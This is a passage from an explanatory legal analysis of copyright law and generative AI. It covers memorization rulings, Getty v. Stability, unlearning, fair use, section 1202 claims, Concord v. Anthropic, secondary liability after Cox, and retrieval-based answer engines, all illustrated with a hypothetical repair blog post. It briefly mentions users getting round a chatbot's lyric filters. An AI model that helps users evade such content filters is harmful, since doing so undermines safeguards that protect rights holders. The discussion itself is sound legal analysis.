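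The same court ruled the same way on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, whose model generates songs. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but are still copies. They found separate infringements in the training, in the memorization, in offering the model to the public and in its outputs.

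The comparison with an MP3 fits a song that the model can reproduce. It fits the rest of the training data poorly, because an MP3 encoder preserves every recording it is given, while a model preserves only a small minority of its training works, and does so by accident. Both rulings are based on works that were reproduced recognisably. A writer whose text has never appeared in a model's output would have trouble proving memorization, even before the Munich court.

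### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claims about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). The judge, Joanna Smith, later had the court's order state that Getty had pursued those claims to the end of the trial and then abandoned them, to make clear that she had not decided them.

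Getty's remaining claim was about the finished model. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an imported article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy, whatever they contained, because producing them had involved copying its pictures. It did not claim that the weights held any of its images, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized one.

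Smith accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, because Parliament meant the law to cover any means of storing electronic copies, and that now includes cloud storage. But she held that a model that does not store or reproduce any copyright work, and never has, is not an infringing copy. This is compatible with an earlier case about Sony game consoles, which held that a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the game data. Getty lost its claims on both importing and dealing, and had very limited success on its trade marks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

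The Munich decision conflicts with Smith's ruling less than The Freelance suggested when it wrote that the Munich court "directly contradicted" it. Smith's case involved no memorized work, whereas the Munich case involved works that the models could reproduce. If a memory chip is an infringing copy while it holds a game, an English court could well decide that weights holding a song are one too.

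Smith allowed Getty to appeal. She called the point novel and important, and said reasonable lawyers could differ on it (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Getty argues on appeal that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work. If Getty wins, that would help the mechanic far more than the German rulings do. A developer that trained a model abroad on the hub post could face a claim for bringing the model into Britain even if the weights kept nothing of the post, provided the same training would have infringed copyright in Britain. If Getty loses, the mechanic would still need evidence of memorization.

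### Removing a work from a trained model

A writer who finds their text in a model will naturally ask the company to take it out. Companies have several ways to respond:

| Measure | What it can achieve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text from the dataset | Keeps it out of future models trained on that dataset | The existing weights |
| Filtering the model's replies | Blocks many verbatim copies | The text in the weights |
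| Unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove a text's influence | May remove the wording | Doubt about whether it has gone |
| Training a new model without the text | Removes it from the new model | A very large bill, and any copies of the old model |

Stopping a model from reproducing a text is easier than removing the text from the model. Fine-tuning can bring out passages that a chatbot would not otherwise give, so a model that no longer reproduces a text after unlearning may still contain it. Deleting a blog post from the dataset also leaves in place a forum thread that contains half the same words.

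Even perfect removal does not undo the earlier copying. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each unauthorised copy is a completed infringement as soon as a company makes it. They compare later removal to a thief returning stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but does not cancel the theft. The comparison assumes that the copying was unlawful. If training on the hub post was fair use, the company has no infringement to remedy in the training, though it may still be liable for a reply that repeats the post.

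Utsunomiya and colleagues also claim that the weights remain an infringing copy after such measures. This is sound for filters, which don't change the weights, but much weaker for successful unlearning. They assume, for the sake of argument, an unlearning method so good that the model behaves exactly like one that never saw the text, so no prompt would extract the text more readily from one than from the other. They reply that the text's value persists in the weights, but copyright protects expression, and a general improvement in fluency is not the mechanic's expression.

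Removal is still worth asking for because it can stop a continuing harm, limit damages and, in a court that follows the Munich reasoning, end the reproduction inside the model. It cannot take away the model's ability to explain how to repair a hub, and the mechanic has no right to demand that. If the model is open-weight, the company can publish a corrected version but cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded.

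## Quoting, summarising and adapting: people and models

Whatever a model's weights contain, the mechanic is most likely to see the hub post again as text in a forum reply, on a rival's blog or in a chatbot's answer. A court compares that text with the original in much the same way whether a person or a program produced it. The law on quoting and summarising developed for human writers, and judges now have to apply it to programs. It works fairly well for deciding whether two texts are too similar, but badly for deciding who did the copying.

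### No number of words is safe

Teachers, publishers and forum moderators share rules of thumb for how much text can be copied, such as 300 words or 10 percent. The United States copyright statute contains no such number, even in its third fair use factor, which concerns the amount taken.

*Harper & Row v. The Nation*, the 1985 Supreme Court case over Gerald Ford's memoir, shows that 300 words is not a safe limit. The magazine got the manuscript before publication and ran a 2,250-word article on it. About 300 of those words were Ford's own, a tiny part of the book but 13 percent of the article. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print extracts first, and it cancelled and withheld half the money. The Court thought The Nation had taken the heart of the book. It also gave a lot of weight to the book being unpublished, so someone who takes 300 words from an open web page starts from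 a better position.

In *Los Angeles Times v. Free Republic* (2000), a federal court in California ruled against a political forum whose members pasted in whole newspaper articles and commented on them. Commenting was a legitimate purpose, but members could have linked to an article or summarised it. The court did not accept that the inconvenience of doing so made pasting the full text necessary. The newspapers also stood to lose visitors and therefore advertising income.

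People who quoted articles online have also won in court. Righthaven, a company set up to sue over newspaper articles, sued many bloggers and forums around 2010. In 2012 a federal judge in Nevada held that a user of the forum Democratic Underground had made fair use of a news report by quoting the first five of its 50 sentences and linking to the rest. An estate agent who had copied eight sentences out of 30 won in 2010, partly because those eight were factual news. Another Nevada judge found fair use where a forum user had posted an entire editorial, but the Ninth Circuit set that finding aside in 2013 because Righthaven had no right to sue.

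Whether the use was commercial does not decide these cases either. The estate agent won although the blog promoted a business. Free Republic lost although its readers paid nothing, and so did the breakaway church that gave away copies of its parent church's book. Copying without profit helps the copier on the first factor, but a free copy can replace the original just as well as one that is sold.

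A cyclist who quotes the tablecloth sentence to say how funny it is has copied 17 of the guide's 600 words and added a comment, which is among the safest kinds of quotation. Pasting all 600 words under "Great guide!" is close to the copying in Free Republic. For anything in between, it helps to ask whether the quoter needed those particular words to make the point.

### The quotation right in the Berne Convention

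Article 10(1) of the Berne Convention requires member countries to permit quotation from a work that has already been lawfully made available to the public. The quotation must be "compatible with fair practice" and no longer than its purpose justifies, but the treaty sets no word limit. Article 10(3) adds that the quoter must mention the source, and the author's name if it appears there. The Nation's quotations from Gerald Ford's memoir would probably not have qualified, because the book was not yet out.

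American courts do not apply the treaty directly, because Congress gave it effect only through American statutes. A cyclist sued in the United States has to rely on fair use, which usually leads to the same result for a short quotation with a comment. Unlike fair use, Article 10 makes credit a condition of quoting.

### Credit, and what section 1202 protects instead

Somebody who pastes the whole hub post has probably infringed copyright even if they name the mechanic, because the owner's rights cover copying, adapting and distributing, whether or not the source is credited. Credit may show good faith, and some licences require it. It can also count against the copier, because it is hard to name a source and then claim that the match was a coincidence. The music publishers suing Anthropic make this argument about Claude in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for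 Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), where they point out that Claude frequently named the songs whose lyrics it reproduced.

American law indirectly protects some credit lines. Section 1202 of Title 17 covers "copyright management information", such as a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and its terms of use. It forbids anyone to remove that information intentionally without permission, or to distribute copies knowing that somebody has removed it. In either case the person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. Some courts call these two mental requirements "double scienter".

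A blogger who deletes the mechanic's name and copyright notice and posts the guide as their own probably meets both requirements. A cyclist who quotes one sentence without naming its author does not, because a fair quotation is not an infringement, so there is none to conceal. The section doesn't cover accidental removal either. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against photographers whose details were lost when a company's property-listing software processed their image files, because they had no evidence that the company knew, or should have known, that this would help anyone infringe.

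#### The AI cases

The section attracts online writers because they can sue under it without registering their copyright. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, used it to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had removed bylines and copyright notices from their articles before training ChatGPT on them. Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the case in November 2024. Federal courts can hear claims only from plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and the sites had no example of ChatGPT reproducing their text without the byline. She also thought this was unlikely to happen, given how much other text was in the training data. In April 2025 she refused to let them file a revised complaint.

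Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, let a nearly identical claim by The Intercept go ahead. He compared removing a byline to copyright infringement, which injures the owner whether or not anyone sees the copy. He kept only the claim against OpenAI for removing such information, and dismissed the claim about distributing copies and all claims against Microsoft. The case is now part of the litigation before Judge Stein.

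If cleaning removed the mechanic's name from the hub post and the text has never appeared in an answer, the mechanic has no injury under McMahon's reasoning but still has a claim under Rakoff's. Rakoff's reasoning seems stronger on infringement, since a copyright owner doesn't have to prove that anyone read a pirated book. But section 1202 is about helping or hiding infringement, and it is unclear whom a missing byline would mislead in a file that only a machine will process.

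A third dispute, *Doe v. GitHub*, concerns how exact a copy must be to support a claim under section 1202(b). Anonymous programmers sued over Copilot, a coding assistant that they said reproduced their open-source code without its licence notices. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot's output was identical to their code. He then let them ask the Ninth Circuit whether the law requires an identical copy, and that court ruled for GitHub in 2026. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling in October against a similar claim by the music company BMG, with a hearing set for February 24, 2027.

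There is a sensible argument for requiring an identical copy, since a person can remove a byline only from a text that carried one, and a new text that resembles the old one never did. But the requirement has the awkward consequence that a program that changes a few words as it copies is legally safer than one that copies exactly.

The publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic* have had more success so far. Hussain and Gordils (2025), in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, report that Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' section 1202 claim in March 2025, partly because they had conceded that some of Claude's answers credited the lyrics. The publishers then amended their complaint to describe how Anthropic had cleaned its data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that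 the company's founders tried two programs for extracting text from web pages. On one test page, jusText kept the owner's name and the copyright notice, while Newspaper removed them, which the founders allegedly considered "a significant improvement". Lee found it plausible that the founders had reason to know the removal would hide Anthropic's own copying.

The choice of program may have an innocent explanation. A notice at the foot of every page is clutter, like a "Read more" button, and somebody who wanted clean prose would prefer the program that removed it. Anthropic argued along these lines that the publishers had alleged what it did but not why. Lee had to assume that the allegations were true. In its later motion for summary judgment, Anthropic contends that the publishers have not shown any removal.

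### Summaries, abridgements and other adaptations

The owner's right over derivative works can cover a text that shares no wording with the original. A Spanish translation of the hub post might share no words with it but would still be a derivative work, because it carries over, sentence by sentence, what the mechanic chose to say and how.

A summary may be a derivative work or may take nothing protected, depending on what it keeps. A summary of facts restates them in its own order and words, while an abridgement keeps the structure and much of the wording of the author's text. That difference matters more than length. In 1999 the federal appeals court in New York found that most of a set of English "abstracts" of Japanese business news articles were infringing. The facts were not protected, but the abstracts followed the articles' information sentence by sentence, in the same sequence. In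 1993 the same court had ruled against a guidebook that retold eight episodes of *Twin Peaks* in detail. The plot, unlike the facts in the news articles, was the author's invention.

The same method of summarising can be safe for one text and risky for another. If a person summarises every step of the hub repair in two paragraphs, they take hardly anything that the mechanic's copyright protects. If the mechanic had posted a short story instead, summarising every turn of the plot at the same length would take protected material, even in new words.

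#### Judge Stein's ruling on novels

This difference decided Judge Stein's October 2025 ruling in the OpenAI litigation. A group of authors alleged that ChatGPT could produce accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim because the complaint attached no examples, and because he had already found that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals.

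Stein considered examples the authors had supplied later, including a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, which disregards a work's unprotected elements and compares the rest. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* quotes his conclusion that the summary conveyed the novel's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. In his view, a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar, and also the outline, which reused the setting, plot and characters. The news summaries, by contrast, had restated unprotected material in a different style, tone, length and sentence structure.

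The ruling let the claim continue but did not decide that the summaries infringed. Stein expressly took no view on fair use, which will now be a large part of the argument. His test would probably also catch many plot summaries in encyclopaedias and student guides, which few people regard as piracy. Fair use is the natural protection for those, because a summary that helps somebody decide whether to read a novel, or discuss it afterwards, serves a different purpose from the novel. An outline for a sequel has a weaker fair use defence, since the novel's author may want to write or license the sequel.

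None of this gives the mechanic much, since a chatbot's summary of the hub post would resemble the news summaries.

### What a model's output can take

*Concord* has the fullest record of what one chatbot gave its users, though most of it comes from the publishers' side. The publishers divide the output into lyrics users asked for directly, lyrics that appeared in response to other requests, and "new" lyrics built on existing songs.

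Direct requests for a work are the simplest case. The publishers say that in their investigation Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for every song in the case. They rely on the Ford memoir decision to argue that fair use does not cover repeating a work on request. They also cite testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models should not output copyrighted content because doing so is illegal. A company can still argue about short extracts and lyrics quoted within a critical discussion, but it would struggle to show that supplying a song's lyrics serves a new purpose.

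Indirect requests are more revealing than requests for the lyrics themselves. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), the publishers cite Anthropic's own records of Claude reproducing lyrics when users asked for translations, chords, homework help or a new song on a given subject. If the publishers describe those records accurately, some users received a copy that they did not want or recognise. The publishers also say that Anthropic's human reviewers, comparing pairs of answers during later training, chose those with accurate lyrics over those with mistakes. Anthropic's filters did not stop everything, and the filing lists "White Christmas" among the songs whose lyrics Claude still produced after the publishers had sued.

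A "new" verse that strings together recognisable lines from two songs reuses protected words. The publishers call such mash-ups unlicensed remixes, which under *Warhol* do not become fair merely by adding something new. But at a hearing on October 21, 2026, Lee said that mash-up lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. A verse that is original throughout takes nothing from any particular song, so the publishers can complain only about its effect on the market. Their lawyer told Lee that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that Lee asked how those requests threatened demand for the publishers' songs and ended the day without ruling.

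*Concord* has no separate category for close paraphrase, perhaps because a paraphrased lyric is hardly a lyric any more, but paraphrase matters a great deal for prose. Suppose a model rewrites the hub post in 600 other words, with one sentence for each of the mechanic's and in the same order. Doing this to a novel would very likely be infringement, but copyright in a repair guide is thin, so most of the paraphrase would be lawful. The mechanic could argue only that the model had copied the anecdote and perhaps the arrangement of faults by noise.

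#### Is the model itself a derivative work?

Some authors have argued that a trained model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on, and that all of its output is too. On that theory, the writer of any text in the training data would have a claim over everything the model produced, even on unrelated subjects. Judge Chhabria dismissed both ideas in an early ruling in *Kadrey*, in November 2023. He called the first "nonsensical", because there was no way to understand Llama's weights as a recasting or adaptation of any plaintiff's book. He rejected the second because the plaintiffs had not identified any output that resembled their books.

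The 1976 House report supports him. A derivative work must incorporate a portion of the original in some form, so a detailed commentary on a novel, or a piece of music that the novel inspired, ordinarily does not infringe. Learning from a text is closer to being inspired by it than to incorporating it. A model that has memorized the tablecloth story, however, does incorporate part of the post. The mechanic could then argue more simply that the weights contain a copy, and calling the model a derivative work would add little.

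### Who answers for output that a user asked for

When a person pastes the hub post into a forum, that person is clearly the one who copied it. When a chatbot reproduces the post, the direct infringer (the one who did the copying) could be either the user, who typed the request, or the company, which built, trained and runs the system. If it is the user, the company may still be liable for the user's infringement under contributory or vicarious infringement, two doctrines that the courts developed and the Copyright Act does not define.

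#### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers whom record companies had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Court reversed unanimously. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. The provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that an owner can now show such intent in only two ways:

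- The company induced the infringement. An example is *Grokster* (2005), where a distributor of file-sharing software took active steps to encourage illegal copying.
- The company sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. The video recorder passed this test in 1984, because people also used it to watch programmes at a more convenient time.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without a real explanation.

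A general chatbot has substantial lawful uses, and no major developer advertises its product as a source of pirated text. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make suits over users' infringement harder to win against AI companies too. In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter predicts "profound implications" for online businesses generally.

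*Cox* seems to have affected *Concord* immediately. In October 2025 Lee had allowed the publishers' contributory claim under the older, looser test, because Anthropic's filters against lyrics, and its study of how users got round them, plausibly showed that it knew of specific infringements. After *Cox*, that knowledge would no longer be enough. On April 20, 2026, less than four weeks after the decision, the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims for good. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason.

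Dropping the vicarious claim is more surprising, since the Supreme Court had declined to review that doctrine. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to stop it. An AI company can stop a great deal of infringement, so direct profit is harder to prove. The appeals court in *Cox* found no direct profit because customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. But Lee allowed the claim against Anthropic partly because business customers pay for each request and each reply. If both approaches survive, a chatbot company's liability could depend on whether a user pays by the month or by the word, which seems odd.

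#### Who made the copy

*Cox* does not protect a company that did the copying itself, so the publishers' remaining claim is that Anthropic infringed directly. PayAuthors reports that Anthropic blames its users and says many of the outputs in evidence came from prompts by the publishers' own agents.

Direct infringement requires a deliberate act, which lawyers call "volitional conduct". Owning the machine is not enough, so a copy shop does not directly infringe when a customer uses its self-service copier. In a 2014 dissent about a television streaming service, Justice Scalia contrasted the copy shop with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A chatbot resembles both. The user decides what to ask for, as in a copy shop, but the company supplied the text, as a video-on-demand service supplies its films.

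The publishers argue that Anthropic chose the training data, stored it and built the system that delivers it, and that holding users responsible instead would penalise people for infringements that they "never requested and could not control". This argument is strong for a user who asked for a new song and got an old one, weaker for one who typed a song's title and asked for all the words, and weaker still for one who tricked the system into ignoring its filters. A court could sensibly reach different answers for these users, which may be one reason Lee has pressed both sides about categories of output.

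Courts have often accepted that a copy delivered to an owner's investigator, like those the publishers used, can prove infringement, since owners could otherwise rarely catch anybody. But an owner who asks for a copy has in a sense authorised it, and tests show only what a system can do. Both problems would also apply to an example that a mechanic got by testing a chatbot at home. Logs of ordinary users' conversations are better evidence, but few plaintiffs can get them before a lawsuit is under way. In August 2026 Anthropic complained that the publishers' second suit contained no example of an infringing output, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026).

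### Three outputs from the hub post

Suppose that a chatbot gives three users the following text. The position would be much the same if a rival blogger had published it.

| Output | Text | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| One quoted sentence | One mechanic advises: "Count the pawl springs before you lift out the planet cage." | Almost certainly free |
| A summary of the method | Take off the left-hand cone and lift out the planet cage. Clean and grease everything, then reassemble it in reverse order. | Free |
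| A retelling of the anecdote | "My first hub came apart on my mother's good tablecloth, and the springs took off like startled crickets", and so on to the end of the story | Probably infringes, unless fair use applies |

The chatbot can copy the quoted sentence freely because there are so few ways to give that advice, not because the sentence is short or credited to a mechanic. The tablecloth sentence is protected wording, so quoting it would require fair use. Quoting that single line in an answer about how mechanics write would probably qualify. An answer that gathered the forty funniest lines from the blog would be much harder to defend, because readers could get the blog's best material without visiting it.

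The summary takes only the method, so neither the user nor the company needs permission or a defence. Section 1202 does not apply either, because there is no infringement to conceal. The mechanic may reasonably resent the summary more than the other two outputs, because it is the most likely to replace a visit to the blog.

The retelling changes several words but keeps the scene, the order and the crickets, which made the anecdote the mechanic's. If the story takes up 90 of the post's 600 words, it is 15 percent of the post but most of its protected expression. Coincidence would not plausibly explain the crickets, so they would be evidence of copying, like the four fictitious listings in Rural's phone book. Fair use would also be difficult to argue, because someone who asks how to repair a hub does not need to know about the tablecloth, and the retelling entertains readers just as the original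 did.

Who would be liable depends on how the words got into the output. A general model is unlikely to have memorized a story that appeared once or twice in its training data, so the system probably fetched the page or received the text from the user. If the user pasted in the post and asked for a light rewrite, the company's role is much like the copy shop's, because the user chose and supplied the work. If the user asked only how to repair a hub, the company's system chose the text, and the case for treating the company as the copier is far stronger. In either case, a user who then publishes the story on another blog makes a new copy and can be liable for it, even if they have never heard of the mechanic.

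## Retrieval: answers built from live web pages

If a chatbot retells the tablecloth story, it is most likely working from a copy of the page that the surrounding system fetched seconds earlier. Retrieval raises the question of whether a company may copy a particular page to answer a question that the page itself answers. This is narrower than the question raised by training, which is whether a company may copy billions of texts to build a model.

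### From a question to an answer

Suppose a cyclist asks an AI search product how to rebuild a three-speed hub. A typical system then works through four steps:

1. It finds pages, either in an index that a crawler built in advance or by sending a fetcher to the web while the cyclist waits. Many products use the index to choose an address and the fetcher to get the current text.
2. It cuts the pages into passages and ranks them by how closely they match the question.
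3. It puts the best passages, or a whole page, into the model's input along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
4. The model writes the answer, and the system may add links to the pages it used.

| Stage | What the company copies | How long the copy usually lasts | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | The whole post | Until the next crawl or longer | Nobody outside the company |
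| Live fetch | The whole post | Seconds, or longer in a cache | Nobody outside the company |
| Model's input | Some passages or the whole post | Until the answer is finished, or as long as the product keeps the conversation | Usually nobody |
| Answer | Anything from a few facts to the full text | As long as the conversation is saved | The user |

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a writer has far more control over it than over training. If the mechanic corrects a torque figure in the post, answers can give the new figure the next day. If the mechanic deletes the post, the system can no longer retrieve it once the stored copies expire.

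### Why a ruling on training does not settle retrieval

Under *Warhol*, a court judges each use by its own purpose, so it would consider retrieval separately from training. The best argument for training is that no single text matters much, but a retrieval system picks the mechanic's post about hubs out of billions of pages because of what the post says. The company can therefore explain why it needed that particular text, which Anthropic had trouble doing for the song lyrics. However, the company's purpose is much closer to the mechanic's, since the cyclist wants the same thing from the answer as from the blog.

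In its 2025 study, the U.S. Copyright Office considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the system summarises or abridges the pages it fetches, such as news articles, than when it gives users links.

The California rulings for Anthropic and Meta therefore give a search product only limited help. A loss on training wouldn't settle retrieval either, because a company could train entirely on licensed text and still need a defence for each page it fetches. *Ross* comes closest to involving both training and retrieval, but its product retrieved passages from free court opinions, so only the copying for training was in dispute.

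Judge Stein has both questions before him in the OpenAI litigation. In an October 23, 2026 brief, the news publishers argued that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, and that they never gave an implied licence (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). They were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

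### Pointers and substitutes

American courts ruled on search engines that copy other people's work long before chatbots existed. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), an image search engine had copied 35 of Leslie Kelly's photographs, made thumbnails from them and deleted the full-size files. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use because they helped people find pictures, whereas Kelly had taken the photographs for people to look at. Enlarging a thumbnail made it blurry, so it was no substitute for the original.

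*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) was harder, because the plaintiff also licensed small versions of its nude photographs for mobile phones, which Google's thumbnails could in principle have replaced. The Ninth Circuit still found fair use. It called a thumbnail "a pointer directing a user to a source of information", and nobody had shown that any user had downloaded one to a phone. The court also held that Google did not display the full-size pictures, because its page only told the user's browser where to fetch them. AI companies can't rely on that part of the ruling for the answers their products generate, because their own servers send the text.

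In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), the defendant was a news-monitoring company that had copied AP articles. Its paying customers chose keywords and received reports that gave each matching article's headline, a link, its opening and a short passage around the keyword. Customers clicked through on only 0.08 percent of the excerpts from the AP articles in the case. Judge Denise Cote, of the federal court in Manhattan, rejected Meltwater's comparison of itself to a search engine and found that it was selling a clipping service that competed with AP's own licensees.

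In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit considered a service that recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. Clients could search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes, and Fox challenged only the viewing. The court accepted that helping clients find a clip quickly was somewhat transformative. But it found that clients could see nearly all the Fox content they wanted, because most news segments are shorter than ten minutes, and that TVEyes was keeping revenue Fox could have earned from licences.

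All four companies copied whole works internally, but that did not decide any of the cases. The courts considered what reached the user and whether it was enough to replace the original. A link is not a defence by itself, since Meltwater supplied one with every excerpt and still lost. A company can strengthen its position by limiting what it shows, as Google did when it withheld parts of every scanned book.

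An AI answer fits this line of cases awkwardly because it usually consists of new sentences. If those sentences contain only facts, the answer doesn't infringe, even if it keeps readers away from the source. The company then has to defend only the copies that the user never sees. It can argue from *Kelly* that copying a whole work is fair when the copying makes a lawful result possible. The publisher's best reply is that Arriba copied pictures to help people find them, whereas an AI search product copies articles so that people needn't visit them. That reply seems strong when the product repackages a news site's current reporting all day, but weaker when it fetches a single page of repair instructions.

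### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

Fourteen news and magazine publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian developer whose Command models can search the web. They alleged that Command answered questions with verbatim articles, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries" detailed enough to replace the article. They also alleged that, with retrieval switched off, Command often responded to requests for a specific article by inventing one and attributing it to the publisher.

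In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the claims over summaries, users' infringement and trade marks (McMahon (2025), *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*). The publishers had attached 75 examples to their complaint. Fifty allegedly contained verbatim copying and 25 mixed it with close paraphrase, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). Cohere argued that its summaries differed from the articles in tone, style, length and sentence structure. McMahon answered that some outputs copied several whole paragraphs, and she declined to set a minimum amount of copying.

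Judge Stein had earlier found ChatGPT's news summaries too different from the articles to infringe. His ruling and Judge McMahon's probably differ mostly because the judges had different examples before them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) called Cohere's argument almost frivolous in light of the 75 examples, and suggested that Cohere may have had other, less literal summaries in mind. If so, McMahon has yet to rule on the ordinary case of a summary in fresh words.

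The publishers' own investigators had produced the examples, and Cohere said they broke its terms of service to get them. McMahon thought the examples were sufficient at this stage. How the examples were produced will probably matter more at summary judgment or trial, according to the blog.

McMahon let the claim over users' infringement proceed partly because Cohere knew or had reason to know of the infringement, but four months later the Supreme Court held in *Cox* that knowledge is not enough for liability. Her separate finding on inducement is more likely to stand. Cohere had advertised Command as a way to keep up with the news, and its free demo included a pre-filled request to summarise technology news.

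Cohere did not ask the judge to dismiss the claims over training or over crawling sites to answer questions in real time, according to the trade group News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, so the ruling did not decide whether fetching the pages is fair use. The parties have since exchanged evidence, and a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on using AI (Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*).

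### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity's answer engine searches the web and writes a reply with numbered citations. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. Their complaint emphasized that Perplexity invited users to "skip the links", which comes close to admitting that its answers are meant to replace visits to the sites it cites. Perplexity responded publicly that the publishers wanted to own facts. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but her ruling addressed only where the case should be heard.

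The New York Times sued in December 2025, alleging that Perplexity copies its articles to produce answers that repeat or closely track them, and that it attributes invented material to the newspaper. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a chart dated August 29, 2026, lists both cases as open. It also shows suits against Perplexity by the Chicago Tribune, Encyclopaedia Britannica and CNN, as well as Reddit's case over access barriers. Retrieval is the main issue in most of these suits, so they may test it more cleanly than the OpenAI litigation, where much of the argument is about training.

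### Like Company v. Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the European Union's highest court came from Hungary and is mostly about retrieval. Like Company runs ad-funded websites, one of which covers Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and the worries of critics, details that were not in the article.

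Like Company relies on a separate right that a 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court asked about both training and answers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the chatbot reply in those questions as "partially identical" to the publisher's page, which overstates how closely the dolphin answer matched it.

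In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. His provisional view was that EU law generally permits training under its text and data mining exception.

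His test for retrieval is less favourable to Google. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, a chatbot can infringe the publisher's reproduction right in two situations:

- It reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

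A provider is responsible for such answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have silently agreed to this use. He reasoned in part that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may disappear from search results.

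The test requires recognisable expression as well as replacement. A summary that states every fact in the article in different words may therefore be lawful even if it leaves the reader with no reason to click. A close paraphrase can still infringe, because it can keep the article's way of telling the story. Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe.

Critics had doubted that a chatbot's answer reaches "the public". One of them, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz, thought a mostly private answer about a freely available article could hardly count, according to CEPA, an American think tank. Szpunar responded that a chatbot makes an article available to the public when its answers systematically reproduce recognisable expression. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argued in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, that paraphrased summaries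 fall outside the press publishers' right if they stay within the "very short extracts" that the directive exempts.

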